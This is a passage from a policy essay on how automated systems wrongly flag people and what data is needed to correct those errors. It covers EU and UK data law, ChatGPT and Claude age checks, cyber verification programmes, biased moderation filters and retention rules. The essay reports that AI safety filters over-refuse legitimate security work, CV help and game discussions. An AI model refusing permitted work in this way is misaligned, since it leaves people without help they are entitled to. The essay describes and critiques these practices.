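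Article 4a also gives no general licence to record more of what people do. A bank might want to know customers' medical costs because these explain why its system wrongly flags disabled people. But the bank would be using this information to decide individual cases, and would need it again whenever a customer's payments looked odd. That would require another exception, most likely the customer's explicit consent. The customer could consent more freely if the bank released the account first or accepted another kind of proof.

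The permission also covers only AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under the definition it reproduces, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate an output. Hand-written rules, such as the Dutch student-finance agency's points system and the income averaging behind Robodebt, probably fall outside this definition. An agency using such rules would need another legal ground to hold labels and measure any harm the rules cause.

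### Does deletion suit a system whose errors drift?

Condition (e) is written as if bias only needs to be corrected once. But error rates change when an operator retrains its model or different people start using the service, and a correction can fail on new cases, as Amsterdam's did.

An operator can check for bias again without keeping anyone's label. In the worked example, a sample of 300 wrongly flagged people contained about 52 atypical ones. After a successful repair, a new sample of 300 would contain about 15. If the bank drew a fresh sample every year and the number climbed back toward 52, it would know the bias had returned.

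Repeated questions also expose far fewer people than a permanent register. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, a register of all 100,000 people's labels would expose close to 10,000 people on average over ten years, while ten yearly samples of 300, each kept for a week, would expose fewer than one.

Deletion harms small groups more, because an auditor may need several years of records to see a pattern. The auditor can keep yearly totals and add them up, but a total of two or three people may reveal who they are. Deletion also makes repeated corrections harder, because a developer who reweights the training data needs labels at each retraining. The developer would have to ask everyone in the data for their labels again or show that it had not yet corrected the bias.

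Much depends on when a bias counts as corrected. If a good result on old data were enough, Amsterdam would have had to delete its labels before the pilot that revealed the reversal. On a more sensible reading, an operator could keep the data until it had run a test on live cases, with a fixed retention period as the outer limit. The law's wording seems to allow this, though no court has ruled on it.

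### How wide should the exception be?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, reviewed the draft of Article 4a in January 2026 with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported a wider exception in principle but objected to the Commission's loose drafting.

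The Commission had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. The authorities wanted to restore the strict standard. To prevent abuse, they also wanted to limit the permission outside high-risk systems to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They asked for examples, since the Commission had given none. They found it unclear whether the draft required testing or only permitted it.

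Lawmakers accepted most of this. The final version requires strict necessity, describes the kinds of harm and rules out any duty under paragraph 2. A recital gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. But lawmakers did not adopt the words "sufficiently serious", so an organisation is the first to judge whether a suspected bias matters enough.

Some of the authorities' own statements support a wide exception. They acknowledged that uncorrected bias may put more people at risk than the test does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. Payment checks, for example, can freeze someone's money but are not on the high-risk list. According to the regulation's recitals, deployers can cause bias too. This fits the Dutch student-finance checks, where most of the disparity arose after the scoring.

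However, every organisation that uses the permission holds a sensitive file, even if only briefly, and judges for itself whether it meets the conditions. It records its reasons internally, and a regulator may never read them. Deletion rules can also fail in practice, as they did with the Dutch tax authority's records of second nationalities. The wide permission is still reasonable because an audit needs to hold little data, but its safety depends on regulators inspecting the organisations' recorded reasons.

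### The unfinished revision of the GDPR

The European Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025 as part of a package. Another part would revise the GDPR, and lawmakers have not yet agreed on it.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that it would not always cover information that could identify someone. A company that held coded ethnicity labels but could not link them to names might then have argued that data protection law did not apply to it. The data protection authorities opposed the change in *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 2/2026* (February 2026). National governments also rejected it, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

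The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that the position would allow the use of sensitive data, with safeguards, to train AI models and to verify people's identity from biometric data. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that it would make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection. A permission to train on sensitive data could matter more to overseers than Article 4a if it were not limited to correcting bias.

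Negotiations on a final law can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Its groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments. On 19 November a coalition of campaigners was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The GDPR's existing rules continue to apply in the meantime.

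### Equality data in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after it left the EU, including data minimisation and the ban on using special category data without an exception. But its Data Protection Act 2018 contains an exception for equality monitoring, which lets an organisation use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation where this is necessary to check whether groups receive equal treatment, with a view to promoting equality.

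The British exception doesn't depend on whether a system uses AI, so it can cover hand-written rules and simple record matching. An organisation relying on the exception may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, or in a way that is likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. People can also require the organisation in writing to stop using their data.

No rule requires the organisation to delete the labels once it has corrected a bias, though it may not keep them longer than it needs them. This makes it easier to monitor errors that change over time, but also easier for sensitive files to accumulate.

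The Equality Act 2010 also gives British public bodies a duty to consider equality, and private banks have no equivalent duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the Act's duty because the force had never tried to verify that its facial-recognition software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

Overseers do not always collect data when the law allows it. The auditors of HMRC's Child Benefit checks could not establish whether the errors fell more heavily on some ethnic groups. The 2018 Act would probably have let HMRC collect ethnicity data from a voluntary sample of the roughly 14,400 eligible families it had investigated.

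## What do AI companies collect to correct wrong flags on their users?

Companies that run AI chatbots use software to scan conversations for fraud, cyberattacks and work on biological weapons, and to estimate which users are children. When the software wrongly flags someone, the company usually asks for more data to correct the error, as a bank or a welfare office does. But AI companies also hold what people have typed, which may include a medical worry, a family quarrel or an employer's source code.

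### Adults whom ChatGPT treats as teenagers

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users on consumer plans. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model combines a user's stated age with how long the account has existed, what hours the user is active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (late 2026) also lists the general topics the user talks about. The estimate can override the date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of use.

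If the model classifies a user as under 18, the account stays open, but ChatGPT limits violent, sexual and some other content and may switch off some features. OpenAI applies the same limits when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. This protects children whose age the model cannot estimate, but it also restricts adults OpenAI has little information about, such as someone who opened an account last week.

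An adult wrongly flagged as a minor has to verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, to get the adult version back. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives the images, but it receives a date of birth or an estimated age, even though confirmation that the user is an adult would have been enough.

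Verification also ends some monitoring, because OpenAI stops estimating a user's age once they have verified it. An adult can show their face once, or have OpenAI assess the topics they discuss and the hours they are active for as long as they use the service. At the 1% yearly chance of a leak assumed earlier, a selfie stored for seven days has about a 0.02% chance of leaking, so for people who trust Persona, the selfie may be a smaller privacy risk than continued monitoring.

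In January OpenAI promised that adults it had wrongly restricted would always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. On a later help page, the company says that verification is not available to every account.

### Which adults are misjudged?

OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. Privacy depends more on how often it misclassifies adults as minors.

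Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors, and the system catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would restrict 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so about one in three restricted users would be an adult. Lowering the threshold to catch more minors would make more adults choose between submitting a selfie and using a restricted service.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. Many objected less to the extra step than to being misread by a chatbot and having to give more personal details to prove it wrong. Such complaints cannot establish which adults the system misjudges most. Based on the signals the system uses, likely candidates include mature students who ask about coursework, teachers, new users and people who keep unusual hours.

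Adults of 18 or 19 are probably the worst affected, because they behave and look like 17-year-olds. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment of age checks, found that estimating age from a face is widely available but inaccurate near the age limit. Young adults whom the selfie check also misjudges will need to provide an identity document, which reveals far more than a selfie.

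The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns that checks based on passports or credit histories could exclude or indirectly discriminate against people who lack them, so it advises offering a choice of methods. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also recommends a choice, for privacy reasons. It says the most private methods are often the least available, so users should be able to pick the most private one open to them instead of trying methods in a fixed order.

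### When a wrong flag closes the account

Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. In December 2025 it announced that it would deactivate the accounts of people it suspected were younger, according to Gizmodo. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor loses the whole service, so they have more reason than a ChatGPT user to hand over whatever the company asks for.

The check itself can be an obstacle for blind and low-vision users. In *Help with age verification*, a post on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, someone describes trying to verify their age for Claude. They needed a second device to scan a code on the screen, and the only one they had was a school laptop. They got in through Yoti, an age-checking app, because they had enough sight to find the code with their phone's camera, which someone with no sight might not have managed.

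Some US states now make app stores verify users' ages and pass the result to developers. Anthropic uses that result but cannot see or change the store's record, so an adult recorded as a child must appeal to Apple or Google. This way, Anthropic holds less data but can't correct the mistake.

People whom Anthropic has flagged for other reasons can also appeal through an identity check. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that users who might otherwise have been banned can submit a document and a selfie, from which the system makes a face template. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the policy's list of data, which includes the number on the document. OpenAI lets people cover that number in its age check.

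Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic sets the retention period, but the page does not state it. Anthropic says it will not share the data for marketing but will respond to valid legal demands, which could matter to an undocumented migrant who fears immigration officers. The Next Web notes that the investment firm Founders Fund has backed both Persona and Anthropic, so the two companies are less separate than customers might assume.

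### Security researchers who look like attackers

A person who asks an AI model to find weaknesses in a program may want to repair them or exploit them, and the request looks the same in both cases. Analysing the request more closely can't always separate the two, so OpenAI and Anthropic ask who the person is. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made good-faith security work harder.

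OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in, and they must pass an identity check. Organisations apply separately and provide identification and information about their professional use case. Approved users get fewer refusals, but still get some.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a security weakness is real. They must show an original government photo ID, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. The next level, Red Team Access, is open only to organisations and lets them run authorised attacks on their own systems. An organisation needs separate approval to do security work for its customers. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must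 have been registered for at least a year and have two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference.

These requirements fall hardest on people who work alone. A freelance tester may be as skilled and honest as one employed by a bank, but can't get Red Team Access by disclosing more. Free users of Claude can't apply at all. Anthropic also refuses digital and temporary paper documents, which may be all that someone has while waiting for a replacement or a residence permit. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym have to reveal their names to a company, even if they have good reason to hide them from their own government.

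Location can matter as much as conduct. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions and says it cannot approve accounts from elsewhere. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. That risk is real, but the rule resembles a fraud check that scores people by country, and an honest researcher in the wrong country cannot provide any fact that would change the result.

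### When verification fails

Some applicants supply everything and still fail. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports passing Persona's check and then receiving a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case or find out what was wrong. The same person had passed Anthropic's check at once. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi describes a certified bug bounty hunter (someone who reports security weaknesses to companies for a reward) whose identity check kept failing and restarting. These two complaints don't show how common such failures are.

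OpenAI's guidance confirms part of the first account. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits that a technical error in its process led it to remove access from some approved individuals. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

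Both companies handle a single blocked request better because they collect selectively, asking about that request instead of the person's whole career. Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email that approved users can report a suspected false positive through a form, and that staff will review that specific block. OpenAI asks for the request's identifier, a brief description with sensitive parts removed, and whether the user owns the system or has permission to test it. It tells people not to send passwords or confidential data about third parties.

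Verified users also accept more monitoring. To look for misuse, Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme except organisations already exempt from retention on its most capable models. An independent researcher must therefore give up the privacy of their conversations to get fewer wrong flags, but a large bank may not have to.

This programme loosens only the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's filters for biological research stay in place at every level, so a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions keep triggering them can't use the programme to get answers, whatever documents they offer.

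### People whose language looks suspicious

Filters can also misjudge people because of how they write. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that models trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. This was partly because the people who labelled the training tweets often misread the dialect. Labellers who were told which dialect a tweet was probably written in were significantly less likely to call it offensive. They needed to know the dialect only while labelling, so the finished filter would not have to know any user's race.

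A similar problem appeared in software that claims to detect AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary.

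Both findings concern older tools, and later results differ. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built new detectors using essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate schools. Their detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no sign of bias against non-native speakers. That supports the view that the earlier errors came from poor features and unrepresentative data. But exam essays on set questions are more uniform than school or office writing, so a detector that works on them may do worse elsewhere.

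Content moderation has improved less clearly. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services often relied on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They over-flagged posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argued against hatred. They also missed hateful messages in coded language. The services have probably changed since, so the results might now differ.

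Companies can look for wrong flags without learning anything about their own users. They can pay speakers of a dialect to write sample messages, run the messages through the filter and count the wrong flags. Under the AI Act's exception for correcting bias, a European company that wanted to label its users by ethnicity would have to show that such samples were not enough. But a student whose work a detector has flagged may need to hand over drafts and an editing history to prove authorship. If the detector is biased against non-native speakers, they will face that demand more often than native speakers.

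### How long companies keep a flagged conversation

Someone has to see what triggered a wrong flag to correct it, so deleting all data immediately would make appeals harder. The companies keep different kinds of data for very different periods. The figures for consumers come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and those for businesses come from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and OpenAI's developer documentation. An API lets a business's own software use a model.

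| Data | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| A consumer's Claude chat, after the user deletes it | Up to 30 days |
| A consumer's Claude chat that software flags for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |
| The score that the software gave the flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Business conversations with Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days, or longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
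| Conversations through OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days by default, or longer for legal or safety reasons |

Most flagged conversations may be harmless if misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve real misuse, and a filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so about 92% of the conversations the company then kept for up to two years would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

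Anthropic may keep a score for seven years, five years longer than the conversation it was based on. Once the company deletes the conversation, neither the user nor a reviewer can check whether the software judged it correctly. Anthropic does not say that it deletes scores earlier when flags turn out to be wrong. A successful appeal ought to remove the score as well as the block.

### Why companies want to keep more

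Both companies argue that single conversations reveal too little. From June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for businesses it had previously promised no retention. It argued that espionage by governments and large extortion campaigns can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involves credentials stolen from a business, and that this is hard to spot without knowing what the business's normal traffic looks like.

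OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that wider context helps to distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. That is plausible, since a request to test a password system looks less alarming after 20 messages about repairing the same system. But for someone whose ordinary work is unusual, a month of history may only add more requests that resemble an attack, much as HMRC's longer travel records made more families look suspicious.

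Many business customers objected to retention because they have their own confidentiality duties. Anthropic mentions rules about who may see privileged legal material and drug safety reports. Ordinary users object because the record might leak or somebody might demand it later, which is closer to why welfare claimants object.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the business conversations that the company retains. A small group of approved reviewers can read them only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

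### Leaving the data with the customer

Both companies have also designed systems to monitor conversations without keeping readable copies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares OpenAI's version, previewed in August, with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them in a form that only the customer's keys can unlock. Software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards likewise keeps the data in the customer's cloud account and sends flags to the customer's staff.

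The customer can then see the full alert and decide whether to show the AI company more to support an appeal. Reviewers who know the business should also recognise legitimate work more often than outsiders would. But the employee who typed the message may be worse off, because if a filter misreads their dialect or a question about their own illness, the flag goes to an employer who knows who they are and can dismiss them.

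OpenAI makes exceptions to zero retention. After giving notice, it may withdraw the option for particular customers and models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read conversations that its software flags. The law also requires OpenAI to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, so it keeps suspected images for manual review even when a customer has chosen zero retention.

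These arrangements are for businesses. An unemployed migrant or a disabled student is more likely to have an ordinary consumer account, which does not let them keep flagged conversations on their own computer and decide who reads them.

### Studying conversations in bulk

A company can also look for mistakes in its filters without anyone reading individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic describe one such method in *Clio*:

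1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a short description of each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that cover too few people or conversations, and staff see the descriptions of the rest.

Anthropic compared these groups with its filters' decisions and found that the filters had wrongly flagged several kinds of harmless conversation. These included job seekers' requests for help with CVs (which contain personal information), programmers' questions about network security, and players' discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Staff could correct the filters for all these users without asking any of them for a document.

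The method still requires software to process every conversation, and it protects privacy only if the models leave out private details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google proposed *Urania*, a version that uses differential privacy to give a mathematical guarantee. Both versions hide the smallest groups from staff. If a filter keeps misreading the requests of 30 people who write in the same rare dialect, their group may be too small to appear, and the company will then learn of the mistake only if they complain.
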